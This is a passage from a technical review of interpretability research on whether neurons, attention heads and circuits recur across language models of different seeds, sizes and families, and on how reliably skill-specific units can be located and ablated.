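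A second measure was the excess kurtosis of each neuron's value before the nonlinearity, which reflects the neuron's inputs rather than its outputs. In Pythia and OpenCLIP's image models, this kurtosis rose with model size for Rosetta neurons and stayed flat or fell slightly for other neurons.

For image models, the researchers also showed GPT-5.4 the 20 images that most activated each neuron and asked whether they shared a single visual feature. The proportion of "yes" answers rose with model size for Rosetta neurons and fell for the others. To check GPT-5.4's judgments, they showed it ten new images, five of which activated a given neuron, and asked it to predict which ones did. It was right 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

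All three measures show the same trend, but the way neurons were selected could explain part of it. Gurnee and colleagues had found that neurons with close counterparts tend to have high kurtosis. If matching picks out roughly the most selective neurons, a group that makes up 5% of a model's neurons will be more selective on average than one that makes up 17%, even if the neurons as a whole are no different. Comparing the most selective 5% of neurons at every size, whether or not they recur, would help separate this effect from a real change in the neurons.

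A neuron with high kurtosis can also have more than one meaning, since it could respond strongly to two rare, unrelated things. The original abstract of *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* described Rosetta neurons as "increasingly monosemantic" with scale. The revised abstract describes their growing selectivity as consistent with increasing monosemanticity, which is closer to what the measurements show.

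The prediction that crowded neurons make up a growing majority as models get larger would fit the observation by Bills and colleagues that larger models have fewer neurons with good explanations. A random sample of neurons would come mostly from that majority, so the recurring neurons could become clearer without much effect on the sample's average clarity.

### A shift toward code and mathematics

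If larger networks have room to isolate less important features, more of their recurring neurons should respond to specialized material. To test this, the researchers collected the 20 passages that most activated each Rosetta neuron in Pythia models of different sizes. They sorted the passages by source into code, mathematics, formal and scientific text, general prose, and conversation. Each category's score was its share of the passages divided by its share of all tokens. Code makes up 12% of the tokens, for example, so a score of 2 would mean that 24% of the passages were code.

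As the models grew, the scores for code and mathematics rose, while those for general prose and conversation fell. Qwen2.5 also shifted toward code and mathematics. Random samples of 1,000 non-Rosetta neurons had some preferences too, but these did not change consistently with model size. All the Pythia models trained on the same mixture of text, so a larger share of code in training can't explain their shift.

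The mathematics category contains only DM Mathematics, a collection of computer-generated exercises that makes up 3% of the tokens. Mathematical papers from arXiv count as formal and scientific text. A neuron that responds to the layout of the exercises would count as a mathematics neuron, so the result does not show that larger models share neurons for mathematical reasoning.

The evidence for code is stronger because it includes the highly selective JavaScript neuron in Pythia-6.9B. For removal methods, the shift suggests that a narrow skill is more likely to have a recurring neuron in a large model than in a small one.

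### Does a small model's neuron reappear in a larger one?

The researchers matched each model only with others of about the same size, so we cannot tell from the scaling law whether the neurons shared by smaller models have counterparts among those shared by larger ones. They found 3,156 shared neurons in two Pythia-160M models and 5,178 in two Pythia-410M models. The larger set could contain counterparts of nearly all the neurons in the smaller set, or of only some of them.

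Under the capacity model, a feature important enough to get its own neuron in a small network should also get one in every larger network trained on the same text. Matching Pythia-160M with Pythia-410M should therefore recover most of the 3,156 neurons. If the larger model instead split broad neurons into several narrower ones, many of the 3,156 would have no close counterpart.

Gurnee and colleagues avoided comparing models of different sizes because calculating all the correlations would have taken a lot of computation. That is less of an obstacle now, since matching a small model with a large one would take less computation than the same-size comparisons at about 30 billion parameters.

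Methods for aligning layers of unequal size already exist in research on model merging, which combines the weights of several models into one. The survey *Deep Model Merging* (2024) describes one that aligns neurons by optimal transport. *Transport and Merge* (2026) applies optimal transport to language models with different architectures. It adds a term that spreads out the links between units, so every unit in one model has at least a tiny link to every unit in the other. These links are useful for combining weights, but a further test would be needed to decide which units have a true counterpart.

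The most direct comparisons between model sizes are of whole layers or learned features. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) stitched together a smaller and a larger model from the same family, connecting their residual streams in each direction with a linear map plus a constant offset. The table gives the increase in each stitched model's loss over that of the model that supplied its last layers.

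| Models | Small model first, large model last | Large model first, small model last |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M and 160M | 27% | 17% |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 11% | 9.1% |
| Gemma-2 2B and 9B | 39% | 8.3% |

The combined models still predict text reasonably well, so the two sizes must represent much of the same information in compatible ways. Starting in the small model raises the loss more than starting in the larger one, probably because the small model's early layers have not computed everything that the larger model's later layers use. With the two GPT-2 models, starting in the small one gave a loss of 3.08, almost the same as the small model's own 3.07.

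Chen and colleagues also transferred individual directions. A probe trained on Pythia-70M and applied to Pythia-160M through the map classified text about as accurately as one trained on Pythia-160M itself. They also transferred steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behavior. Vectors from Gemma-2 2B that switch the language of a response worked well in the 9B model for some languages and poorly for others. Such a map can transfer a skill's direction to a larger model, but it mixes all the coordinates and does not identify a neuron there to switch off.

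*Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) matched features instead of neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a layer's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. The researchers paired each feature of one model with its most correlated feature in another. Their comparisons included Pythia-70M with Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B with Gemma-2 9B. They then dropped pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or padding, pairs with no strongly activating word in common, and pairs in which several features matched the same one. Between 10% and 30% of the pairs remained.

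This share is not comparable with the share of Rosetta neurons, because the filters remove some features that may well recur, such as those for punctuation. The middle layers of the 6-layer Pythia-70M were most similar to the middle layers of the 12-layer Pythia-160M, so relative depth is a better guide than layer number for locating units.

However, relative depth may not be a reliable guide for a particular skill. *Repetition Neurons* (2024) describes separate searches of Gemma-2B and Gemma-7B for neurons involved in a model's tendency to repeat itself. The top 0.5% of neurons were mainly in the last layer in Gemma-7B, but not in Gemma-2B. Switching them off also did less to prevent repetition in Gemma-7B, even though more neurons were switched off. Switching them on in Gemma-7B still had a large effect on repetition.

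Other neurons in the larger model may be able to produce repetition when the ones already located are switched off. An engineer moving from Gemma-2B to Gemma-7B would therefore have to search a different part of the network, and might also have to switch off a larger share of neurons to get the same result.

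## Skill-specific units in different model families

Gemma-2B and Gemma-7B come from the same developer. Two claims about models from different developers are easy to confuse. One is that the same search finds units for a skill in every family. The other is that the units in one family correspond one to one with the units in another.

Even if a search finds 50 neurons for French in each of two models, and switching them off ruins both models' French, the models could still divide French differently. For example, a neuron for French verbs in one could have no counterpart in the other. This would matter to an engineer who hopes to reuse what an earlier team learned about each neuron, though not to one who reruns the search on every new model.

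### Running one search on many families

Kryvosheieva and colleagues ran their grammar localizer on seven models from seven developers, with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. For each of 67 grammatical phenomena, they used half of the sentence pairs to locate the top 1% of units, then set those units to zero. They tested the model on the other half, counting a pair as correct when the model gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Accuracy fell by 7.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.7 points when they zeroed a random 1% of units. Switching off the located units also lowered accuracy more than switching off random ones when the researchers used 0.5% or 5% of units, or set units to their mean instead of zero.

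The size of the loss varied widely between models. Gemma-3-4B lost 20.9 points and Mistral-7B lost 12.7, while four others lost between 3.9 and 5.5. DeepSeek-LLM-7B lost only 0.8 points, less than the average loss from random ablation, and its results were inconsistent across phenomena. Without Gemma and Mistral, the mean loss would be 3.9 points.

A localizer always returns a list, because some units always rank in the top 1%. In DeepSeek, switching off the listed units hardly impaired grammar. An engineer therefore has to run an ablation in each new model to find out whether the localizer worked. DeepSeek may spread its grammar over many more units, or other units may compensate for the ones switched off. Size is an unlikely explanation, since Mistral is slightly larger than DeepSeek. Even in Gemma, the comparison with random units does not show that the damage was limited to grammar, because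 the located units could matter for text in general.

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *The LLM Language Network*, where they searched for language-selective units by comparing units' responses to sentences and to lists of non-words. Kryvosheieva and colleagues report that switching off these units impaired language performance more than switching off the same number of other units.

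Using a very small set of stories, AlKhamissi and colleagues found no strong evidence of units specialized for theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs and desires to others. *On Emergent Social World Models* repeated the search on 20 models from the Qwen-2.5, Llama, Falcon-3 and Gemma-2 families, using far more material. One of its localizers compares stories about false beliefs with stories about other false information. For example, a man has a false belief if he looks for his keys where he left them, unaware that someone has moved them. An outdated bus timetable also contains false information, but understanding it requires no theory of mind.

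The researchers built eight localizers from four kinds of stories and switched off at most 1% of a model's units each time. As a control, they switched off the same number of units, chosen for responding least to the contrast. Across all models and localizers, switching off the located units lowered accuracy on theory-of-mind questions more than switching off the control units did. But on the statistical model's scale, the drop was 0.25 and the difference from the control was only 0.06, so much of the damage may not depend on which units they chose. Three of the eight localizers, which used stories about beliefs or economic games, accounted for most of the difference from the control.

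This evidence is weaker than the grammar study's. An average over 20 models can show an effect even if some families have none, and the predicted pattern did not hold for every localizer.

Skill neurons have been found in both RoBERTa, which has only an encoder to read text, and T5, which also has a decoder to write the answer. *On the Relationship between Skill Neurons and Robustness in Prompt Tuning* trained five sets of soft prompts in both models for each of eight datasets, which covered sentiment, paraphrases, ethical judgments and inference. In both models, only a few neurons were highly predictive for each dataset. RoBERTa's best neurons were about as accurate as the whole RoBERTa model, and T5's were as accurate as the whole T5 model or slightly less so. The method reads activations at the soft prompts, so it could search only T5's encoder, and the decoder may contain better neurons.

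### Do related skills share units in every family?

Researchers can also compare how much the units for two skills overlap within each model. If the units for subject–verb agreement overlap with those for determiner–noun agreement in every family, the families organize grammar in a similar way, even if their individual units don't correspond.

Kryvosheieva and colleagues found such a pattern for agreement. The table gives the overlap between the sets of units located for two phenomena, averaged over all seven models, where chance overlap is 1%.

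| Kind of agreement | Correct example | Overlap within the kind | With other kinds of agreement | With other grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner–noun | "these cats" | 68.9% | 22.1% | 8.2% |
| Subject–verb | "the cats sleep" | 40.3% | 23.2% | 6.8% |
| Anaphor | "the girl saw herself" | 23.1% | 15.3% | 5.7% |

Phenomena in the other groupings that linguists use did not share more units with each other than with phenomena outside their group. Two phenomena involving quantifiers, for example, shared 2.1% of their units with each other and 3.0% with phenomena from other groups. No unit in any model was in the located set for all 67 phenomena. The most general unit, in Gemma, was in the sets for 52.

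Some of the overlap may reflect changes in wording rather than grammar. To check this, the researchers replaced nouns or verbs in correct sentences with others of similar length and frequency, which changed the meaning but kept the grammar correct. The units that responded to these replacements overlapped with the agreement units by 13.3%, not far below the 15.3% overlap between the units for anaphor agreement and those for the other kinds.

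The comparison between languages covered only Gemma. Units for agreement in Russian overlapped with those for English by 10.0% on average, and units for Chinese by 2.2%. Across 57 languages, pairs with more similar syntax shared more units for subject–verb agreement (rank correlation 0.46). It is not known whether other model families share units between languages in the same way.

*On the Relationship between Skill Neurons and Robustness in Prompt Tuning* ranked the neurons in RoBERTa and T5 by how well they predicted the answers to each dataset. In both models, the rankings were similar for datasets of the same type, such as two collections of film reviews, and much less similar for datasets of different types. The correlations between rankings were generally higher in T5, perhaps because many of its neurons are inactive on most inputs.

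In the theory-of-mind study, switching off the located units also lowered accuracy on pragmatics, which includes understanding irony and other non-literal language. In the models selected for a further test, it similarly impaired the ability to keep track of objects in a story. These skills seem to share units, so removing theory of mind this way would probably damage the others too.

Such overlaps could help engineers predict side effects. If agreement phenomena share units in most model families, an engineer who removes one kind of agreement from a new model should test the other kinds first.

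### Neurons matched across families

The overlap results don't show whether a particular unit has a counterpart in another family. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* found mutual best matches between neurons in all 14 pairs of models from the Pythia, OPT, GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 families. The scaling law is based on these matches.

Pythia-160M has 3,156 neurons (8.6%) with a mutual match in a copy trained from another seed, and 2,672 (7.2%) with a mutual match in the smallest GPT-2. More than 90% of its neurons therefore had no match even when only the seed changed. Changing the architecture, training text and tokenizer as well reduced the number of matches by only about 15%. The true reduction may be smaller, because the two models split text into different tokens, and averaging activations over them can hide some similarities.

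The counts do not show whether the neurons that match GPT-2 are mostly the same ones that match the other Pythia seed.

Matched neurons can also sit at very different depths. Pythia-160M, OPT-125M and the smallest GPT-2 all have 12 layers. One neuron in the first layer of Pythia matches a neuron in the first layer of OPT and one in the tenth layer of GPT-2. A search limited to nearby layers would have missed the GPT-2 neuron. The researchers found no consistent pattern across model sizes in where Pythia's matches with OPT lie, although Pythia-6.9B had a concentration in its early layers.

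### The JavaScript neuron

Few of these matches have a known connection to a skill. The best-documented exception is the JavaScript neuron in Pythia-6.9B (layer 16, neuron 11,168), which matches one in OPT-6.7B.

To choose the JavaScript neuron, the researchers had a language model label each matched neuron based on the 20 passages from the Pile that activated it most. From the neurons labeled as related to JavaScript, they chose the one with the highest average activation on its 20 passages. They used the same rule to choose a comparison neuron from the unmatched neurons in the same layer, and made both choices before testing either neuron on the code collection.

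The collection, CodeSearchNet, includes 58,025 JavaScript functions, which make up about 6% of its tokens. The researchers ranked all functions in the collection by a neuron's average activation and took the highest-ranked ones until they had 16 million tokens, about the size of the JavaScript portion. They trained GPT2-1.5B, which had seen little code, on each selection and measured its perplexity on other JavaScript functions.

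| How the functions were selected | F1 for finding JavaScript | Perplexity on JavaScript |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 6.73 |
| At random | 0.06 | 3.59 |
| By the unmatched neuron | 0.09 | 3.23 |
| By the matched neuron | 0.98 | 3.02 |
| By the true labels | 1.00 | 3.01 |

The matched neuron was almost as good as the true labels. The unmatched neuron also responded to other web programming languages, especially PHP. A statistical filter that needs examples of JavaScript scored 0.83. Asking Pythia-6.9B to name the language of each function scored 0.98, the same as the neuron, but took twice as long because it used all 32 layers.

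The result shows that one neuron can detect a narrow subject almost perfectly and also have a counterpart in another model family. It is limited evidence for a general rule, mainly because the researchers tested only one matched neuron and one unmatched neuron. They chose the matched neuron from all layers of the model but the unmatched one from a single layer, so a better unmatched JavaScript neuron could exist in another layer. They did not repeat the test for Python, Java, Go, Ruby or PHP, so we do not know how many programming languages have such a neuron.

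The test also covered only the Pythia neuron in the pair. The OPT neuron is its best match, but it could still be a worse detector of JavaScript. Running the same test on the OPT neuron would show whether it shares the specialization.

A language model labeled the unmatched neuron's strongest passages as JavaScript, but the neuron was barely better than chance at finding JavaScript. Someone who chose which neurons to remove by looking at their top 20 passages could easily be misled in the same way.

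### The same skill at different depths

*What, Where, and How* (Wilam, 2026) found that the units for code skills do not sit at a similar depth in every model family. The study compared Qwen2.5-Coder-7B with DeepSeek-Coder-V1-6.7B on 58 Python constructs and 57 Rust constructs, which are elements of the language such as loops or import statements.

For each construct, Wilam wrote prompts that use a keyword in its grammatical role, and others that contain the same word in a comment, a string or a variable name. A unit counts as active if the absolute value of its activation is above 0.5. Let A be the set of units active on every prompt in which the word has its grammatical role, and B the set active on every prompt in which it does not. The concept fraction is

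|A \ B| / |A|

where A \ B is the set of units in A but not in B. It is high if most of the units in A respond to the construct and not just to the word.

Largely the same constructs had high concept fractions in Qwen and DeepSeek, with a rank correlation of 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust. But the fraction peaked at different depths. In Qwen it peaked at about layer 19 of 28 for Python and layer 17 for Rust, while in DeepSeek it peaked at layers 6 to 7 of 32 for both languages. These peaks are roughly two thirds and one fifth of the way through the models, so the different numbers of layers cannot explain the gap.

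The choice of cutoff might explain some of it. Activations can differ in scale between models and between layers, but Wilam used a cutoff of 0.5 everywhere. For six Python keywords that Wilam examined in detail, DeepSeek had almost no active units until layers 10 to 12, so an early peak in the fraction for these keywords would depend on very few units. In Qwen's late layers, nearly every unit was active. Adjusting the cutoff to each layer's typical activation would make the comparison fairer.

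Qwen also represents the constructs at every depth. Linear probes trained on its activations distinguished grammatical uses of a keyword from other uses with at least 97.6% accuracy in all 28 layers. The peak is the layer where the units separate a construct from its keyword most clearly, but other layers may still contribute to the skill.

Wilam tested the located units by ablation only in Qwen and only for Python. For four constructs (import, try, while and assert), switching off the located units at layers 18 to 21 lowered the probability of the correct token more when the keyword had its grammatical role than when it did not. This difference was clearly larger than when the same number of random units were switched off. Two more constructs passed by small margins, and one failed. There is no such test for DeepSeek, so the location of the peak in its fraction doesn't show whether the early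 units matter for writing code.

Wilam also compared equivalent constructs in Python and Rust, such as loops. In both models, many of the units for a Python construct also served its Rust counterpart (the average shared fraction was 0.39 in DeepSeek and 0.20 in Qwen). Ranked by shared fraction, the seven pairs of constructs fell in a similar order in the two models, with a rank correlation of 0.79 calculated from Wilam's figures. Nine Rust keywords related to the type system shared many units in Qwen (average Jaccard index 0.54, compared with 0.11 for random groups), but Wilam did not detect this cluster in DeepSeek.

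With only two models, we cannot tell whether the architecture, training text or random initialization caused these differences. But the differences do show that a layer number from one code model can be a poor guide to another, even when the models are similar in size and purpose.

Units for other skills may be at more consistent depths across families. The most predictive neurons in both RoBERTa and T5's encoder were mainly in the upper layers, perhaps because a neuron can predict an answer well only after the model has done most of its computation. Wilam cites *Language-Specific Neurons* (Tang, Luo and colleagues, 2024), which found neurons specific to one natural language mainly in the top and bottom layers. If this pattern holds in a new family, an engineer would know which layers to search first but would still have to find the neurons within them.

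### When should clean neurons have counterparts?

*Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) gives a mathematical account of when separately trained networks should develop the same neurons. It concerns identifiability, a guarantee that training recovers the true variables behind the data, up to some simple transformation.

Suppose n hidden variables, z, determine each input. For an image, they might include the amount of fur or the number of wheels. The label probabilities are softmax(W*z), where W* is a fixed matrix. A network receives the input but not z, computes m activations h(z), and predicts the label with softmax(U h(z)), where U is a learned matrix. The rank of W*, written n′, is the number of independent combinations of the hidden variables that affect the label.

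If m is at least n′, every network with the lowest possible loss has the form

h(z) = Az + ν(z), with UA = W*

Here A is a matrix and ν(z) is a part of the activations that U ignores. Apart from ν(z), the activations are a linear function of the hidden variables. Two such networks therefore represent the same information about the label, but their individual neurons need not match, because each neuron can be a different mixture of variables. If m is smaller than n′, the best network is generally nonlinear and this guarantee fails.

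A stronger result holds under stricter conditions. The network must have exactly as many neurons as there are hidden variables, and neither the variables nor the activations can be negative. The proof also assumes a particular distribution for the variables and a fixed total variance of the activations within classes. Among the networks with the lowest loss, the one with the smallest average squared activations then has the form

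h(z) = DPz

where P changes the order of the variables and D multiplies each one by a positive number. Every neuron represents exactly one variable. Two networks of this kind would match perfectly, neuron for neuron, once someone had put their neurons in the same order.

Keeping activations small favors separate neurons because mixing variables in one neuron raises the average sum of squared activations. For example, suppose two independent hidden variables, z₁ and z₂, follow exponential distributions with mean 1. Each has variance 1 and an average square of 2. If each neuron represents one variable, the total variance is 2 and the average sum of squares is 4. If the first neuron instead represents (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and the second represents z₂, the total variance is still 2, but the average sum of squares rises to 5. The increase comes from the product z₁z₂, which has a positive average because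 neither variable can be negative.

Training does not always reach this solution. Zhou and Klindt trained small networks on artificial data with five hidden variables and measured how well individual neurons corresponded to individual variables, on a scale up to 1. Only three of ten networks reached 0.9 within a million training steps without weight decay, while all ten did with a weight decay of 0.03. If language models behave similarly, families trained with different amounts of weight decay could differ in how many of their neurons have counterparts in other models.

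Language models almost certainly violate the strict conditions, because nothing makes their number of neurons equal the number of variables behind human text. Zhou and Klindt therefore tested a looser prediction, that neurons which isolate one variable more cleanly are more likely to have a counterpart in another model. A similar prediction follows from the capacity model behind the scaling law. Zhou and Klindt used an automatic interpretability score as a proxy for how cleanly each neuron isolates a variable, and compared it with the neuron's highest absolute correlation with any neuron in the other model.

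The relationship was positive in all 12 comparisons among four image models. It was also positive but weaker among the language models GPT-2, Pythia-70M and TinyLlama. In recordings from the visual cortex of two macaques, the correlations were 0.16 and 0.14, and neither was statistically significant.

The language models might show a weaker relationship because their neurons are less alike, or because of how they were tested. Their interpretability scores were close to the maximum, so the researchers had to use a finer version of the score to tell neurons apart. They also ran the models on the 100,000 most frequent words in Wikipedia, each without surrounding text. This suits neurons that respond to particular words, but a neuron for medical writing or JavaScript may need a longer passage to become active. The result is therefore weak evidence about the specialized neurons that a removal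 method would target.

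## Attention heads, circuits and expert modules across seeds and sizes

The same kinds of attention head appear in many models, often at about the same point in training, but the particular head that does a job, and often its layer, changes from one model to the next. The idea that larger parts of a model recur more reliably than neurons is therefore only partly true of heads. Pythia-410M has 98,304 neurons but only 384 attention heads, so if retrained models divide the same work differently among their neurons, the differences might even out within a head or a circuit.

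### How an induction head works

The clearest case of a recurring part is the induction head, which makes "Potter" more likely after "Harry" if "Harry Potter" appeared earlier in the text. This behavior requires two heads in different layers.

At each token i, an attention head computes a query vector q_i and a key vector k_i. The attention from token i to token j, which is either the same token or an earlier one, is

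A(i, j) = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ exp(q_i · k_m / √d), summed over m = 1, …, i

where d is the length of the vectors. Attention is high when the query at i and the key at j point in similar directions. The two heads then work as follows:

1. At the first "Potter", a previous-token head in an early layer attends to "Harry". It adds to the residual stream at "Potter" the information that the preceding token was "Harry".
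2. At the second "Harry", an induction head in a later layer computes a query that matches the key of any token preceded by "Harry". The first "Potter" has such a key, so it receives most of the attention.
3. The induction head copies the identity of "Potter" into the residual stream at the second "Harry", which raises the score of "Potter" as the next token.

The second head uses the first head's output, so it must be in a later layer. The mechanism doesn't determine either head's number or exact layer.

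Trott gives two reasons to expect such heads in many models. The heads operate directly on token sequences, without requiring any human concept, and they help predict the next token, which training rewards. The capacity model of recurring neurons would lead to the same expectation, because repeated phrases occur in every kind of text.

Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, studied four seeds of a two-layer model with 3 million parameters and no feed-forward layers. In the main seed, heads 1 and 4 of the first layer attend to the previous token, and heads 6 and 7 of the second layer are induction heads. They made small changes to each head's weights and measured how the resulting changes in overall loss varied with changes in the prediction of particular tokens. Tokens that continue a repeated phrase have a distinctive profile across heads, and earlier work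 had used such profiles to identify the induction circuit's heads in all four seeds. Two-dimensional maps of the profiles, compared by eye, also looked much alike across the seeds.

### The same timing in different layers

Trott measured previous-token heads in nine seeds each of Pythia-14M, 70M, 160M and 410M. For each head h and each sentence of n tokens, the score is the average attention from a token to the one before it:

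R_h = (1/(n − 1)) Σ A_h(i, i − 1), summed over i = 2, …, n

Trott scored every head at 16 training checkpoints, using sentences from ten English stories. Strong previous-token heads generally appeared around step 1,000, after about 2 billion of the 300 billion training tokens. A single curve based only on the training step explained 95% of the variation in the strongest head's score across all 36 models.

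The timing is less exact than this figure may suggest. Pythia's early checkpoints are at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, then at 1,000, so heads that appeared 300 steps apart in two models could first show up at the same checkpoint. Still, the heads consistently appeared in the first 2% of the 143,000 training steps.

The position of previous-token heads varied much more. In Pythia-14M, which has six layers, the strongest ones were in layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others. Positions varied even more between model sizes, although later layers generally attended less to the previous token.

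Larger models developed these heads slightly earlier and reached higher scores. The higher scores may partly be a selection effect, because Trott used the strongest head in each model and larger models have more heads to choose from. Trott did not switch any heads off, so the experiment shows where the heads attend but not how much the models depend on them.

Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, added ablation and a task closer to a skill, word-sense disambiguation. An example is recognizing that "lamb" means meat in "marinated lamb" and an animal in "friendly lamb". A model scored well if the distance between its vectors for "lamb" in two sentences predicted how closely people judged the two meanings to be related. The researchers then looked for heads that attend from the ambiguous word to the word that settles its meaning.

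In all nine seeds of Pythia-14M, the largest changes in attention to the deciding word came between training steps 1,000 and 2,000. The head that attended most to that word was in layer 3 in about half the seeds and in layer 4 in the rest.

However, this may be the same finding as Trott's. In the sentences used to compare seeds, the deciding word always came immediately before the ambiguous one, so an ordinary previous-token head would score highly. Rivière and Trott checked for this in the main Pythia-14M model by inserting words between the two, as in "friendly sort of lamb". One of the two leading heads still attended to "friendly", but the other, which had scored highest on the original sentences, switched to "of". They did not report this check for the other seeds, so some of the heads they found there may have no special role in word meaning.

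The researchers ablated a head by setting its query and key weights to zero, which makes the head spread its attention evenly over the available tokens. In Pythia-14M, zeroing the two leading heads, separately or together, lowered the score by 21 percentage points more, as a share of the model's original score, than zeroing other heads in the same layer. In Pythia-410M, they zeroed the six heads that attended most consistently to the deciding word. The extra loss was about 30 times smaller in absolute terms, and there was no extra loss in the layer whose vectors best matched human judgments.

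Six of Pythia-410M's 384 heads are a much smaller share than two of Pythia-14M's 24, so a smaller effect was likely. Other heads may also do the same job, as other neurons may do for repetition in Gemma-7B.

### Matching every head

Researchers chose to study induction and previous-token heads because they are simple and useful, so these heads might be unusually consistent. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) compared all heads. They trained 26 configurations of small GPT-style models, using 50 different seeds for most configurations and five for the 12-layer ones.

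For each head, they took its table of attention values on a prompt and computed the cosine similarity with the table of every head in the same layer of another copy. They averaged the similarities over 100 prompts, kept the best match and then averaged over copies:

S(h) = (1/(N − 1)) Σ max s(h, h′), with the maximum over heads h′ in the same layer and the sum over the other N − 1 copies

In an 8-layer model with 8 heads per layer, average stability was close to 1.0 in layer 1 and fell to about 0.70 in layer 5. In the deeper models, the middle layers were generally the least stable, and the gap between the most and least stable layers widened with model depth.

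These scores are hard to interpret without knowing what two unrelated heads would score, which could be high. Suppose two heads both put 80% of their attention on the first token, as many heads do, and the remaining 20% on a single token that differs between them. Their cosine similarity is 0.64/0.68, or about 0.94, although they may have quite different functions. Bali and colleagues also found that heads in early and late layers resemble other heads in their own layer more than middle-layer heads do. This makes it easier to find a good match for a head in those layers, even if the match isn't a true counterpart.

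Comparisons between training methods are more reliable because the measure stays the same. Replacing the Adam optimizer with AdamW, which applies weight decay separately from the gradient step, made heads considerably more stable in the 8- and 12-layer models and hardly changed their perplexity. Zhou and Klindt's small networks also converged on the same neurons more often with weight decay. The choice of optimizer may therefore affect how well a located set transfers between retrained models, even if it doesn't affect their performance.

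The researchers also report that the residual stream is more stable than the heads that write to it. They measured the residual stream with CKA, which ignores rotations, and the heads with cosine similarity, so the two scores are not on the same scale. The finding is still plausible, since a computation could be split differently across heads and produce the same total.

Bali and colleagues found that switching off less stable heads in later layers tended to have a larger effect, though the correlations were small and noisy. Ablations in Pythia-160M gave the opposite pattern for neurons, with recurring ones (Rosetta neurons) mattering more. If both results hold up, the most stable heads are not necessarily the ones a model depends on most.

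### One algorithm, changing heads

A circuit can persist when its attention heads change, if the new heads perform the same functions. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, looked for circuits in Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters at checkpoints throughout training. They defined a circuit as the smallest set of connections that preserves at least 80% of the model's performance on a task. The last column of the table gives the correlation between model size and the number of attention heads and feed-forward layers in the circuit.

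| Task | Example | Correct continuation | Correlation with model size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | "Anna and Tom went out, and Anna gave a book to" | "Tom", not "Anna" | 0.72 |
| Greater-than | "The siege lasted from 1732 to 17" | 33 or higher | 0.9 |
| Subject–verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet" | "are", not "is" | 0.72 |
| Gendered pronoun | "Paul is such a good cook, isn't" | "he", not "she" | 0.6 |

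Larger models therefore tend to use more components for the same task. But with at most six model sizes, only the correlation of 0.9 is clearly stronger than chance could produce. These figures are also counts of components, not shares of the model, so a larger circuit could still make up a smaller part of the model.

Tigges and colleagues traced the algorithm in detail only for the first task. It has three steps. Induction heads and duplicate-token heads detect that "Anna" has occurred twice. S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) pass this information on and steer attention away from "Anna". Finally, name-mover heads attend to "Tom" and copy it, while copy-suppression heads lower the probability of "Anna".

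In Pythia-160M, the heads in these roles changed during training. Head 6 of layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and stopped being one at about 30 billion. Successor heads support the greater-than task by promoting the next item in a sequence, such as "Friday" after "Thursday". Head 9 of layer 5 was the main successor head until near the end of training, when head 0 of layer 11 took over the role. The model's performance stayed steady throughout.

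To check whether the algorithm stayed the same, the researchers ablated the heads responsible for each step and measured the effect as a share of the effect of ablating everything that could influence that step. The shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the name-mover and copy-suppression heads. Once the circuit had formed, the shares stayed stable, even when heads changed roles. The larger models also had high shares, with small differences between circuits. For example, the larger models' circuits had duplicate-token heads, but Pythia-160M's did not.

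This is good evidence that an algorithm can persist even when different heads carry it out, but it covers only one simple task in one model family. The method is also biased toward finding agreement, because the researchers selected heads at each checkpoint by testing for the roles they expected. They compared checkpoints and model sizes but not seeds.

These changes of role also matter for models trained further from an earlier checkpoint. Head 6 of layer 4 changed function during training, so an engineer who located the name movers at 10 billion tokens and switched off the same heads at 100 billion would have switched off at least one that was no longer a name mover.

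### When networks learn different algorithms

Biderman and colleagues caution that in some settings even the high-level mechanism varies between models, which then behave differently in unusual cases. The best-studied examples are small networks trained on modular addition, where numbers wrap around as on a clock face, so that 8 + 6 = 2 with a modulus of 12.

These networks place each number a on a circle, at the point

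E_a = (cos wa, sin wa), with w = 2πf/n

where n is the modulus and f, the frequency, sets how far apart neighboring numbers are. A network typically uses several circles with different frequencies. Researchers have described two ways of combining the points for a and b.

The Clock algorithm adds the two angles, which gives (cos w(a + b), sin w(a + b)). To do this, the network has to multiply values from the two inputs, because cos w(a + b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb. The Pizza algorithm instead averages the two points:

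½(E_a + E_b) = cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The second factor has half the angle of the sum, so a later layer can recover the answer by doubling that angle. The first factor is a weakness because it approaches zero when the two numbers are on nearly opposite sides of the circle. With a modulus of 59 and a frequency of 1, the average of the points for 0 and 29 is only 0.03 from the center. With a frequency of 2, the two points almost coincide, and their average is 0.999 from the center. Using several frequencies therefore helps with pairs that a single frequency handles poorly.

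*The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) found that networks switch sharply between the Clock and Pizza algorithms as their width and attention strength vary. This is evidence that architecture can change which algorithm a network learns, but not that changing the seed alone does. Networks also often contain several imperfect copies of the Pizza algorithm.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, recount another disagreement, about networks trained to combine permutations, or reorderings of a list. Chughtai and colleagues (2023) proposed that networks solve both addition and permutation tasks with one general algorithm, which represents each item as a matrix and multiplies the matrices. Stander and colleagues later trained networks under identical conditions and described a different algorithm, based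 on sorting the items into sets called cosets. The two teams disagreed about how to describe the same kind of network, so their disagreement does not show that the networks themselves differed.

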